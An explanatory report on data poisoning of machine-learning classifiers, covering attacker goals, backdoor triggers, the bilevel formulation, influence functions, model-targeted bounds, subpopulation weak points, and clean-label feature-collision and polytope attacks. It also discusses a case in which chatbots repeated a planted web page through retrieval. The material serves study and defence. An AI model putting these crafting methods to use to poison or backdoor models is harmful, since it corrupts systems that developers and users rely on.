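# Data poisoning by people: how fixed, crafted training examples exploit a model's weak points

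## What is data poisoning, and how does it differ from other attacks on a model?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples or alters existing ones so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker has chosen. The added or altered examples are called the poison, and the model trained on them is called the victim model. The attacker doesn't need access to the training program or the machine it runs on. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which industry practitioners feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

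### How a classifier learns

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. For example, a classifier might tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. Its makers collect photographs and label each one with the correct answer. The model is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and at first its answers are more or less random. A second function, the loss, measures the gap between those answers and the labels as a single number, which is high when the answers are bad. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, write the loss as L(D, w), where D is the set of labelled examples and w the weights. Training searches for weights that make the loss small, usually with an added penalty that discourages extreme weights.

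For neural networks, the training program searches in small steps. It computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times, each time on a batch of examples. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients from the individual examples. The program includes a doctored photograph in that average just as it would an unaltered one, so a poisoner can use the photograph to influence the weights.

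Training produces a decision boundary, which separates inputs that the model classifies as, for example, stop signs from those it classifies as speed limits. A deep network can be thought of as two parts. The feature extractor, which is most of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that capture things like shape and colour. The final layer then draws the boundary through the space of those features. Developers often download a ready-made extractor, freeze it and train only the final layer on their own data, which is one form of fine-tuning. Because the extractor is frozen, poison in that data can only move the boundary and cannot change how the network computes features.

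### What an attacker may want

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two road signs to illustrate the crudest goal, which is to lower the model's overall accuracy. The attacker places poison so that the boundary shifts and ordinary signs fall on the wrong side of it. In an early demonstration, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the attack filled messages labelled as spam with words from legitimate mail, so that legitimate mail began to score as spam too. An attack like this is hard to hide, because anyone who measures the model's accuracy on clean examples will see it fall.

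Other attackers have narrower goals. An attacker may want to have one input misclassified and leave everything else as it was. Nelson and colleagues' "focused" attack, for example, kept a victim from receiving one specific email. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attack on speech recognition that changed how a system classified a particular digit spoken by a particular person. An attacker may also target a group of inputs, such as all the mail from one bank. If the group is small, the errors barely change the model's average accuracy.

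A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples, typically with a label of the attacker's choosing, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. A face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify everyone correctly except people wearing a certain pair of sunglasses, whom it identifies as the head of security. The attacker has to tamper with the training data and later put the trigger in an input. Accuracy tests on ordinary inputs usually don't reveal the backdoor because those inputs don't contain the trigger.

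A few attacks fit none of these descriptions. Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning, which aims to make a model slower to answer. Some people also poison data to protect themselves. Several research groups have built tools that alter people's photographs before they post them, to disrupt facial recognition built on scraped images. Goldblum and colleagues report that one of these tools, Fawkes, did not work against real-world systems. Whatever the goal, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the victim model does what the attacker intended.

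### Labels and amounts

Dirty-label poison carries a wrong label, such as "speed limit" on a picture of a stop sign. In its simplest form, the label flip, the attacker changes only the label. Clean-label poison has a label that looks correct to a human checker. For example, a picture of a stop sign is labelled as one, but the attacker has changed its pixels too faintly for anyone to see. Attackers need clean-label poison when experts or automatic tools assign the labels, because they can't choose the labels themselves. A correctly labelled picture can still do harm because a feature extractor sometimes gives similar features to two pictures that look nothing alike to a person.

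Two numbers measure how much poison an attack needs: the poison rate, which is the share of the training data that is poison, and the poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples. The same rate can mean very different counts. One per cent of 10,000 emails is 100 messages, which one person could write in a week, but one per cent of a billion web pages is ten million pages. Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10 per cent of the training set as a small amount, which is a generous assumption about how much an attacker can supply once datasets reach web scale.

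### Neighbouring attacks

People use "poisoning" loosely for several other attacks on a model. The attacks differ in what the attacker changes and whether the model's weights change as a result.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples | Before or during training | Changes them, through the normal training process |
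| Evasion | The input to a finished model | After training | None |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads while answering | After training | None |
| Tampering with gradients or weights | The model's updates, or the weights themselves | During or after training | Changes them directly |

Evasion is the oldest of the attacks that get confused with data poisoning. Someone who sticks tape on a stop sign so that a car misreads it is exploiting a decision boundary that training has already fixed. In the older terms given by Biggio and Roli, a "causative" attacker can manipulate training data, while an "exploratory" attacker can manipulate only the data that the finished model sees. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page in the hope that an AI assistant will follow them when it reads the page. The hidden instructions don't change the model's weights.

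Poisoning is harder to distinguish from tampering, because the literature is inconsistent about where one ends and the other begins. In federated learning, many phones or other devices train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server. According to Goldblum and colleagues, an attacker with one of these devices may control the examples, the labels and the update itself. Such an attacker can send a false update without finding any example that would have produced it. Cinà and colleagues go further and count it as poisoning when a customer outsources the whole training run to the attacker. A hired trainer can change the weights at will, while someone who contributes examples can influence them only through a training procedure that somebody else runs. A hired trainer's success is therefore poor evidence of what a contributor could do, and it is more useful to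 define poisoning narrowly, as attacks made only through training examples.

### The invented hot dog championship

A case from February 2026 is a good test of these distinctions. Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within a day, Google's Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Germain's BBC report in a blog post titled *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), which presents the case as an attack on the data the models learn from.

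Live search is a much better explanation. Many chatbots can run a web search, add the pages they find to the model's input, and have the model compose an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Training a large model normally takes weeks or months and uses data the developer collected beforehand, so a page that was one day old had little chance of being in the training data.

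Other details of the case support this. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini gave the text of the page almost verbatim, and that ChatGPT, when Gizmodo pressed it later, linked to the page and to several follow-ups. After Germain edited his page to insist that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously for a while. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he mentioned a second invented page, about traffic police who hula-hoop. The host searched Google for this during the conversation and got an AI Overview drawn from his website. A rival journalist made her own page to try to take his title, but failed. Germain attributed this mainly to "search engine juice", because his BBC article and some blog posts had repeated his claim, if only to debunk it. That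 advantage makes sense for a system that ranks search results.

Perhaps the best evidence is in the comments under Schneier's post. Less than four hours after the post went up, a reader pasted in an answer from xAI's chatbot Grok that already listed Schneier's blog among the outlets covering the story. This is only a reader's report, and it concerns a different chatbot, but Grok could not plausibly have learned about the post through training that quickly.

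Some doubt remains because nobody outside the companies has published logs of what the systems retrieved. Gizmodo blurs the line between retrieval and training by describing the case as companies scraping the web and feeding the results into their models. A developer could collect Germain's page for a later training run, and the page would then be poison if it changed what the model said without a search. Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that Cinà and colleagues list among real-world attacks, is closer to real poisoning. Microsoft designed Tay to learn language from its conversations with users, and it learned offensive statements from them.

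### From spam filters to support vector machines

The same confusion over terms existed from the start. Biggio and Roli begin their history in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. This was evasion by the definitions above, but people in the spam business called it "Bayesian poisoning", after the Bayesian filters of the time, which scored a message by how often its words had appeared in earlier spam.

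Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) distinguishes attempts to get spam past a filter from attempts to make the filter block legitimate mail by turning innocent words into "spammy" ones in its database. The second is data poisoning as this report uses the term. The article describes a 2004 experiment on this by Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University, who added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Cinà and colleagues date the first indiscriminate poisoning to 2006, in work on computer security, so the Dalhousie experiment may be an earlier example, although it did not test poisoning alone because the extra words were also in the test messages.

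These early attacks relied on rules of thumb about what would confuse a particular system. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, replaced the rules of thumb with calculus. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary so as to leave a wide gap between two classes, and only the examples on the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side determine where the boundary goes. The attacker looks for a single new example x_c, with a fixed label, that does the most damage on a separate set of examples x_k:

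maximise over x_c: L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k))

Here y_k is the correct label, +1 or −1, and f is the classifier trained with x_c included. A term is zero when the classifier gets that example right by a large enough margin, and grows as the classifier's output moves further toward the wrong side. Choosing x_c is difficult because every change to it also changes f. But the trained solution shifts smoothly as x_c moves, provided the same examples still determine the boundary, so Biggio and colleagues could calculate how a small movement of x_c would change the boundary. They copied an example from one class and flipped its label. Then they repeatedly moved it a small step in the direction that raised the loss and recomputed the classifier, until the loss stopped rising.

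The researchers tried the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they chose as illustrations, one crafted image (a poison rate of about 1%) raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each attack started from an ordinary image with a flipped label, which did much less damage before it was altered. In one run, the image was a 7 labeled "1", and the attack gradually straightened its lower stroke until it looked more like a 1. The training sets were tiny, and the results varied a good deal across repeated runs.

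The attack was also white-box, meaning that the attacker knew the victim model's internals and training method, and in this case its training examples too. Biggio and colleagues say it is generally unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the training examples, and suggest that a real attacker could collect a substitute training set from the same source. A black-box attacker, who has no inside knowledge, can train a surrogate model on such a set, craft poison against it, and hope that the poison also works on the victim. Research on single target inputs and on backdoors came later, and Cinà and colleagues date it to 2017.

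Most poison is static, meaning that the attacker fixes it before training begins and does not change it in response to the model as it learns. The doctored 7 is an example. Its designers changed it many times while working on it, but a real victim would have trained on the finished image. With adaptive poison, the attacker chooses examples during training in response to the model's current state or behaviour. This requires a view of the training run that few data contributors have.

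## What makes a model easy to poison at one point and hard at another?

An attacker who fixes the poison before training begins has to work out in advance what training will do with it. Researchers write this task as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another:

choose P from Δ to minimise A(w*), where w* is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

D is the clean training data, P is the poison, and D ∪ P is the two combined. As before, w is the model's weights and L is the training loss. Training ends at the weights w*, which depend on P. Δ is the set of poisons the attacker can use, for example any 50 photographs with changes too faint for a person to see. A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker intended. The victim solves the inner problem by training the model.

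The attacker's goal determines A. Cinà and colleagues write the crudest goal, lower accuracy, as maximizing the loss on a set of clean examples, so A is the negative of that loss. If the attacker wants chosen inputs misclassified, A is the sum of two losses. One is low when the model gives those inputs the attacker's chosen wrong answer, and the other is low when the model stays accurate on everything else.

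The inner problem makes this hard. To score one candidate P exactly, the attacker has to train a model on it, and then train again after every adjustment. For a support vector machine, Biggio and colleagues could calculate how the trained solution would shift. This can't be done for deep networks. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the attacker would have to trace the poison's effect back through the whole of training to make a single adjustment. Attackers therefore approximate. Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced full training with a few steps of it, but reported that the method did not work against deep networks. Later approximations, such as MetaPoison and gradient matching, do work on deep networks when the attack is aimed at one target input.

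### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A toy classifier shows why some inputs are much harder to attack than others. Each input is a single number. The classifier computes the mean of each class's training examples and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer mean, so its boundary lies halfway between the two means. Class A has 50 training examples with a mean of −1, and class B has 50 with a mean of +1, so the boundary is at 0. Every example lies within 0.5 of its class mean.

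The attacker can add points at +3 with the label A. After k of them, the mean of class A is (−50 + 3k)/(50 + k), while the mean of class B is still +1. The point halfway between them works out as

b(k) = 2k / (50 + k)

Suppose the attacker wants a class B test input at 0.2 to be classified as A. Five poisons move the boundary only to 0.182, but a sixth moves it past the input, to 0.214. For a test input at 0.8, 33 poisons move the boundary to 0.795, so the attacker needs 34. The input at 0.2 is a weak point of this classifier because attacking it requires a poison rate of under 6%, compared with about 25% for the input at 0.8.

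The input at 0.8 is four times as far from the original boundary as the input at 0.2, but it requires nearly six times as many poisons. This is because, as the mean of class A moves toward the poisons, the clean points pull it back harder and each poison pulls it forward less, if the force from each point is its distance from the mean. Moving the boundary to 0.2 means moving the mean from −1 to −0.6. The 50 clean points then pull back with a combined force of 50 × 0.4 = 20, while each poison at +3 pulls the other way with a force of 3.6. Since 20/3.6 is about 5.6, six poisons are needed. Moving the boundary to 0.8 means moving the mean to +0.6, where the clean points pull back with a force of 80 and each poison pulls with only 2.4, so 34 are needed.

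The attack that moves the boundary to 0.81 is also easier to notice, because the classifier then labels any ordinary class B input between 0.5 and 0.81 as A. With the boundary at 0.214, the classifier still gets every clean training example right, since no class B training point lies below 0.5.

### Estimating the effect of one example

An attacker can save a lot of retraining by estimating what one more example would do. An influence function provides such an estimate. If z is the new example, the trained weights shift by approximately

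−H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at the model's current weights, and it gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on them. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the total training loss. It measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Where the loss rises steeply, the existing data hold the weights in place and one example moves them little, but the same pull moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. To estimate the effect on a particular target input, the attacker multiplies the shift in the weights by the gradient of that input's loss.

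In the toy classifier, the training loss is half the squared distance from each point to its class mean, summed over all points. For the mean of class A, H is 50, and a poison at +3 has a gradient of −4. One poison should therefore move the mean by an estimated 4/50 = 0.08 and the boundary by 0.04. The first poison actually moves the boundary by 0.039. By this estimate, five poisons would bring the boundary exactly to 0.2, so the attacker would correctly plan for six. For the input at 0.8, the attacker would plan for 21 poisons but need 34. The estimate multiplies the first poison's effect by the number of poisons, so it gets worse the further the boundary has to move.

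Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they were used to find the training examples that mattered most to a given prediction. Cinà and colleagues credit Koh and Liang with bringing them to poisoning in 2017 and with showing that using them is equivalent to following the gradient of the bilevel problem. Koh and Liang attacked a support vector machine trained on features from a neural network, which is much simpler to attack than the whole network. Fowl and colleagues call influence functions "brittle" on deep networks, because the loss of a deep network changes irregularly as the weights move, so a calculation made at one setting of the weights is a poor guide to the loss at nearby settings.

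### Steering training towards a desired model

In the toy example, the attacker's aim could have been "get the mean of class A to −0.6". This restates an attack on an input as an attack on the weights: first choose the weights that would give the wrong answer, then look for poison that makes training end there. The chosen weights are the desired model. (Papers usually call it the target model.)

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gave a simple procedure for the second step. The attacker trains a model on the clean data plus any poison added so far, then searches for the example on which this model's loss exceeds the desired model's loss by the most. The attacker adds that example to the poison and trains again. This all happens before the victim starts training, so the poison is fixed.

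The researchers proved that the procedure works when the training loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley and training always ends at the bottom of it. They measure the distance between the trained model and the desired model by the largest disagreement in loss that any possible example could produce. After T poisons this distance is at most

(L(D, w_d) − L(D, w_c) + α(T)) / (γT)

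In this formula, w_d is the desired model and w_c is the model the victim would get from clean data. The term α(T) grows only about as fast as the logarithm of T, and γ is a constant for the task and the desired model. The difference L(D, w_d) − L(D, w_c) is the desired model's extra loss on the clean data, and the larger it is, the more poison the attacker needs. An attacker who would accept any of several models should therefore choose the one that fits the clean data best.

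Suya and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which no attack can beat however clever it is. Leaving out the penalty on extreme weights, it says that for any other model w

poison count ≥ (L(D, w_d) − L(D, w)) / (the most by which one example can favour w_d over w)

with L here added up over all the examples. The top line is the amount by which w fits the clean data better than the desired model does. If the poison cannot make up that deficit, training will not end at the desired model, because w has a lower loss.

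The researchers tested this on Adult, a US census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The training set had 15,682 people. They picked three groups of low earners whom the clean model classified perfectly and tried to get them classified as high earners. Against a linear support vector machine, 1,866 poisons cut accuracy on one group to 0.5%. No attack could have reached the same model with fewer than 1,667, so this one was close to the best possible. The attacks on the other two groups took 2,097 and about 2,163 poisons.

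Attacks on overall accuracy varied more. When the same kind of classifier had to tell dogs from fish, adding 169 poisons to 1,800 training images lowered its accuracy from 98.5% to 71.7%. When it had to tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, adding 6,192 poisons to 13,007 images lowered accuracy only from 98.9% to 85.9%. The lower bound for the dog and fish attack was 83 poisons, about half the number used, so an attack with fewer poisons may exist. All of these results are for an attacker who knows the training data and method completely and may submit examples with any features and any label.

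### Which groups are the weak points?

*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive online article, used the same procedure to measure how much poison different groups within one dataset require. It began with two artificial clouds of points on a plane, which a linear support vector machine had to separate. The experimenters divided the points into small clusters and attacked each one separately until the model misclassified at least half of its points. They had first tried to get every point in a cluster misclassified, but a few outliers then determined the result.

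When the clouds overlapped or many labels were wrong, the clean model was inaccurate and every cluster was easy to attack. When the model was accurate, the difficulty depended on where the cluster lay. A cluster at the outer edge of its cloud was easy to attack because the boundary could tilt to include it without affecting many other points. A cluster in the middle took more than 800 poisons because the boundary could not reach it without also misclassifying many of its neighbours. The points 0.2 and 0.8 in the toy example differ in the same way. The best predictor of difficulty was the extra loss that the desired model has on the clean data, which is the quantity in Suya and colleagues' theorem. Cluster size had no clear relationship with difficulty.

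The experimenters then turned to the census data and formed 4,338 groups of low earners by combining up to three attributes, such as education and type of work. The clean model already made the intended mistake on 1,602 of these groups, which left 2,736 to attack. The attack on divorced craft and repair workers took 281 poisons and the attack on people who had never married took 1,490, although the clean model classified both groups perfectly.

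Never-married people are presumably a much larger group, so that pair is not a very fair comparison. The article has fairer comparisons between groups that each made up 1–2% of the training set and that the clean model also classified perfectly. Among some of these, the attack was easier when more people with the same attributes earned over $50,000. Those people are clean examples with the label the attacker wants, so they already pull the boundary in the attacker's direction. This explains only part of the variation, because groups with similar shares of high earners still needed quite different amounts of poison, including one pair that differed only in relationship status. The experimenters could not say why, so an attacker would probably have to find such weak points by testing attacks on a surrogate model.

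### Thresholds

Suya and colleagues' lower bound depends on comparing the desired model with other models. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) showed how to calculate the minimum amount of poison without training any models. Training can only settle at weights where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. The clean examples' gradients usually don't cancel out at the desired model, so the poison's gradients have to cancel what remains. The sum of forces in the toy classifier was a calculation of this kind.

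How much poison that takes depends on how far a single example can move the model. In the toy classifier, an example's effect grows with distance, without limit. If the attacker were free to place poison anywhere, one point at +81 labelled A would move the boundary to 0.804, as far as 34 points at +3 would. The effect is also unlimited in least-squares regression, which fits a line by minimising squared errors. Lu and colleagues prove that an attacker can reach any desired model there with any amount of poison, however small.

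Common classifiers are different, because their losses cap the pull. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the number of poisons per clean example must be at least

(w_d · g) / 0.28

where g is the average gradient of the clean examples at the desired model w_d, and w_d · g is positive when making the desired model's weights larger would raise the loss on the clean data. The 0.28 is the most that one poison can contribute against this. If w_d · g is 0.014, for instance, the attacker needs five poisons for every 100 clean examples, and with four no poison of any design will do. If w_d · g is negative there is no minimum, provided that the attacker may use inputs of any size. Real inputs have limits, such as the brightest value a pixel can take, and each restriction can only make the attacker's task harder. Support vector machines have thresholds of the same type.

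Lu and colleagues wanted to explain why attacks on the overall accuracy of neural networks had achieved so little. They compared two ways of changing a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy. An earlier attack that added 3% poison changed the weights by 74% of their original size, but accuracy dropped only to 98.0%. Overwriting the weights directly, with a change of at most 50%, lowered accuracy to 73.2%. Very bad models were therefore nearby, but the poison had not led training to them. One possible reason is that the amount of poison was below the threshold needed to reach them. Even above the threshold, an attack on a deep network can fail, because training can settle in any of many places where the gradients cancel.

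A more recent doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025), also reports that neural networks resist accuracy-lowering poison significantly better than linear models do. However, it finds that a network is easier to poison when a developer applies a ready-made feature extractor to data, such as medical images, that is very unlike the data the extractor was trained on.

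### Brittle features

Besides inputs or groups near a boundary, a deep network has weak points among its features. Evasion attacks revealed these first. In such an attack, a change to an image that no person would notice can make a trained model classify a dog as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such changes exploit real regularities in the data. Some faint patterns occur more often in pictures of cats, and a network learns to rely on them because they help it classify, even though a tiny change to the image is enough to add or remove them.

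Fowl and colleagues used these altered images, known as adversarial examples, as clean-label poison. They trained a surrogate model on clean data, then adjusted each training image to raise the surrogate's loss, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. This avoids the bilevel problem because the surrogate's weights stay fixed while the attacker alters the images.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, a network trained on the altered images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after normal training and 10% for random guessing. Random noise of the same strength reduced accuracy only to 90.52%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a version of the attack that pushed each class towards a particular other class cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%.

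The researchers think the network learned to associate the faint patterns with the wrong labels. If a picture labelled "dog" contains the faint patterns of a cat, the network learns that those patterns mean "dog" and then classifies real cats as dogs. Several checks support this. The victim models fitted the poison almost perfectly, so the altered images had not prevented learning. The victims also confused the same pairs of classes as the surrogate. The strongest evidence came when Fowl and colleagues relabelled the altered images with the surrogate's wrong answers. A network trained on them reached 75.69% accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the pictures contained useful information about a different class from the one on their original labels.

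The attack is much less of a threat from an outside contributor, because it depended on altering the whole training set. When 10% of the images were clean, accuracy recovered to 85.34%, slightly better than training on the clean images alone. When 20% were poisoned, accuracy was 93.65%, less than a point below normal. A network can apparently learn what cats look like from even a modest number of clean cat images. The researchers mainly had in mind a social media company that alters all its users' photographs to make them useless to scrapers.

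Controlling all the examples of one class can also be enough. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. A person who supplies every training picture of themselves is in a much stronger position than someone who supplies the same number of pictures scattered through the dataset.

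### What the attacker knows

Most of these calculations require the clean data, the model, or both. White-box and black-box are the ends of a range, and real attackers usually know some things and not others. The maker of a malware detector may publish its design but keep the training files private and leave some of its features undisclosed. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

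- Features: which of the properties that the model uses does the attacker know about?
- Algorithm: does the attacker know the type of model, its architecture and the way the victim trains it?
- Instances: how much of the training data does the attacker have?
- Leverage: which features can the attacker change?

Leverage means control over the data, which is easy to confuse with knowledge of the model. Someone may know exactly how a model weighs an entry in a public database but be unable to edit that entry.

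To measure how much each dimension of an attacker's knowledge and control matters, Suciu and colleagues built StingRay, an attack that aims to get one target input misclassified. It starts from clean examples that are close to the target and already have the label the attacker wants. It then gives them some of the target's features, while keeping them ordinary enough that a checker wouldn't change their label. The attacker tries the poison on a surrogate model and goes ahead if the surrogate misclassifies the target. The researchers ran 1,717 attacks against a linear support vector machine that detects malicious Android apps, and used 100 target inputs to attack a neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. They limited the attacker's knowledge or control one dimension at a time.

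| What the attacker has | Success against the malware detector | Success against the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and control | 50% | 70% |
| Only some of the features | 12% with 60% of them known, 3% with 20% | 63% with 61% known, 71% with 34% |
| A different algorithm or architecture | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Only part of the training data | 27% with a tenth | 68% with 70% |
| Similar data in place of some or all of the victim's | 21–29% | 62–69% |
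| Control of only some features | 32% | 70–78% |

The attack on the malware detector succeeded less often with each limit on the attacker's knowledge, especially when features were missing, while the success rate on the image network hardly changed. With 100 target inputs, differences of a few points could easily be chance, so the apparent gain from knowing fewer features is probably not real. A likely reason the malware attack suffered more is that the detector had 545,333 separate features, each with its own weight, so a surrogate that lacked most of them was a different model. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, and a cropped picture of a dog is still recognisable, so a surrogate that sees only part of each image probably loses less.

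An attacker with poor knowledge may also not realise how poor it is. When the attacker knew 20% of the malware features, the attack fooled the attacker's own surrogate model 79% of the time but the real detector 3% of the time. The surrogate lacked the features that would have let the attacker see the attack failing.

Leverage mattered a good deal in two other systems that Suciu and colleagues attacked. One predicted which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit, using Twitter posts and official vulnerability databases. An attacker could write posts but could not change the databases, and only 6% of attacks succeeded. The other system predicted data breaches from each organisation's security record. Attacks on it succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario, but only 5% of the time when the attacker could influence fewer of the measurements. The attacker had full knowledge in both cases,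 so the attacks that failed did so because the attacker had too little control over the data.

### Where surrogates fill the gap

A surrogate works well even when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or training method. Fowl and colleagues crafted poison on one type of network, without using any knowledge of how the victim models were trained, and tested it on that type and four others. Accuracy fell to between 6% and 11% on all five. The StingRay results for images are consistent with this. Suciu and colleagues also point out that developers often use open-source architectures, which an attacker can copy.

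Missing data is harder for an attacker to replace, even with similar examples. StingRay builds its poison from clean examples that sit near it and carry the same label, so the poison has less support if the victim never trained on them. Undisclosed features are even harder to replace, as the malware results show, because the attacker has nothing to train the surrogate on.

A surrogate's feature extractor may also differ from the victim's. This is a serious problem for feature collision, which makes poison resemble the target input in the features of one particular extractor. Cinà and colleagues report that such attacks weaken when the attacker doesn't know the extractor, and that crafting the poison against several surrogates at once partly restores their effectiveness. Backdoors can need much less knowledge of the victim, because the attacker supplies the pattern for the model to learn.

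In evasion, a black-box attacker can work without a surrogate by querying the victim model and using its outputs to refine the attack. Poisoners have rarely done this, and Cinà and colleagues find that most black-box poisoning relies on surrogates. Timing alone makes querying awkward, because the model that will train on static poison doesn't exist yet when the attacker prepares it. At best, the attacker can query an earlier version trained on different data.

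## How is poison crafted to get one chosen input misclassified?

An attacker who can choose labels can easily get one input misclassified. To make a model classify a particular photograph of a fish as a dog, the attacker adds that photograph to the training data with the label "dog". A deep network can memorise almost any training set, so it learns the wrong label. A clean-label attacker doesn't control the labels, and whoever assigns them will see a fish. This attacker instead needs pictures that the labeller would correctly label as dogs but that affect training in much the same way as the mislabelled fish.

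### Copying the target input's features

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision. The attacker starts from a base image b, such as an ordinary picture of a dog, and looks for a poison p:

choose p to minimise ‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here f is the feature extractor and t is the target input, the fish. The first term is small when the extractor gives the poison nearly the same features as the fish. The second is small when the poison's pixels stay close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two. The attacker alternates between changing the pixels slightly to bring the features closer to those of the fish and moving the pixels back towards those of the original dog picture. The finished poison still looks like a dog to a person, but the extractor gives it nearly the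 same features as the fish.

If the victim freezes the feature extractor and trains only the final layer, that layer has to fit a point labelled "dog" that lies among the fish. Training rotates the decision boundary until the point is on the dog side, and the target input ends up there too because it has almost the same features. The target is not in the training data, so there is no correct label for it to counteract this shift.

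Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a ready-made image network, with 900 training pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, each using a different target input and a single poison. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, but accuracy on other images fell by only about 0.2 points from 99.5%. Koh and Liang's attack with influence functions succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The attacker needed to know the extractor's weights but not the training data.

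Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The final layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, including the poison, so it could fit every image. With more images than weights, training might leave one unusual dog image on the wrong side of the boundary, since this would raise the loss only slightly.

The attack fails if the victim retrains every layer. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network that started from pretrained weights. They altered one frog image so that the network gave it nearly the same features as an airplane. After training, the decision boundary had hardly moved, and the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs. The attack had relied on a flaw in the network's early layers, which computed airplane-like features from a picture of a frog. Because the poison was correctly labeled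 as a frog, training on it corrected the flaw.

To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues laid a copy of the target input over each base image at 30% opacity, and used 50 poisons made from different base images. The network then could not easily separate the target from the poisons, and training moved the target's features towards the base class along with theirs. About 60% of attacks on birds got them classified as dogs. Attacks on randomly chosen airplanes succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 70% for the 50 airplanes that the clean model had classified with the least confidence. Those airplanes were weak points in the same sense as the toy classifier's input at 0.2. The researchers found that the attack needed the collision, the overlay and the variety of base images together. The overlay also makes the poison less clean, since a careful checker might notice a faint bird on a picture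 of a dog.

A victim who trains from scratch is even harder to attack this way, because the victim's extractor doesn't exist yet when the attacker crafts the poison. Its features will depend on random starting weights and on the training data, including the poison itself. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) tried feature-collision poison on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and it never succeeded at any poison rate.

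### Surrounding the target input

Feature collision also weakens when the victim's frozen extractor differs from the attacker's, since a poison that coincides with the fish in one network may be far from it in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) proposed surrounding the target input with several poisons, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

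f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + c_k f(p_k), where every c_j ≥ 0 and c₁ + … + c_k = 1

The set of all such averages is a convex polytope. With three poisons, it is a triangle with a poison at each corner.

The final layer gives each class a score that is linear in the features, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose "dog" scores higher than "fish" on every poison. Its lead on the target input is the average of its leads on the poisons, weighted by c₁ to c_k, so it is also positive. Any final layer that classifies all the poisons as dogs must therefore classify the target input as a dog too. No individual poison has to resemble the fish, which gives the attacker more freedom to find a set that surrounds it in several surrogate models at once.

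The attacker adjusts the poisons to reduce the distance between f(t) and the nearest weighted average of their features. This distance reaches zero as soon as f(t) touches the edge of the polytope, so the attacker has no reason to bring it further inside. A small difference in the victim's extractor can then leave it outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) instead puts f(t) at the centre by making the plain average of the poisons' features match it. This raised the success rate by about 50% for some victim models. It is also quicker, because the attacker no longer has to search for the weights c_j.

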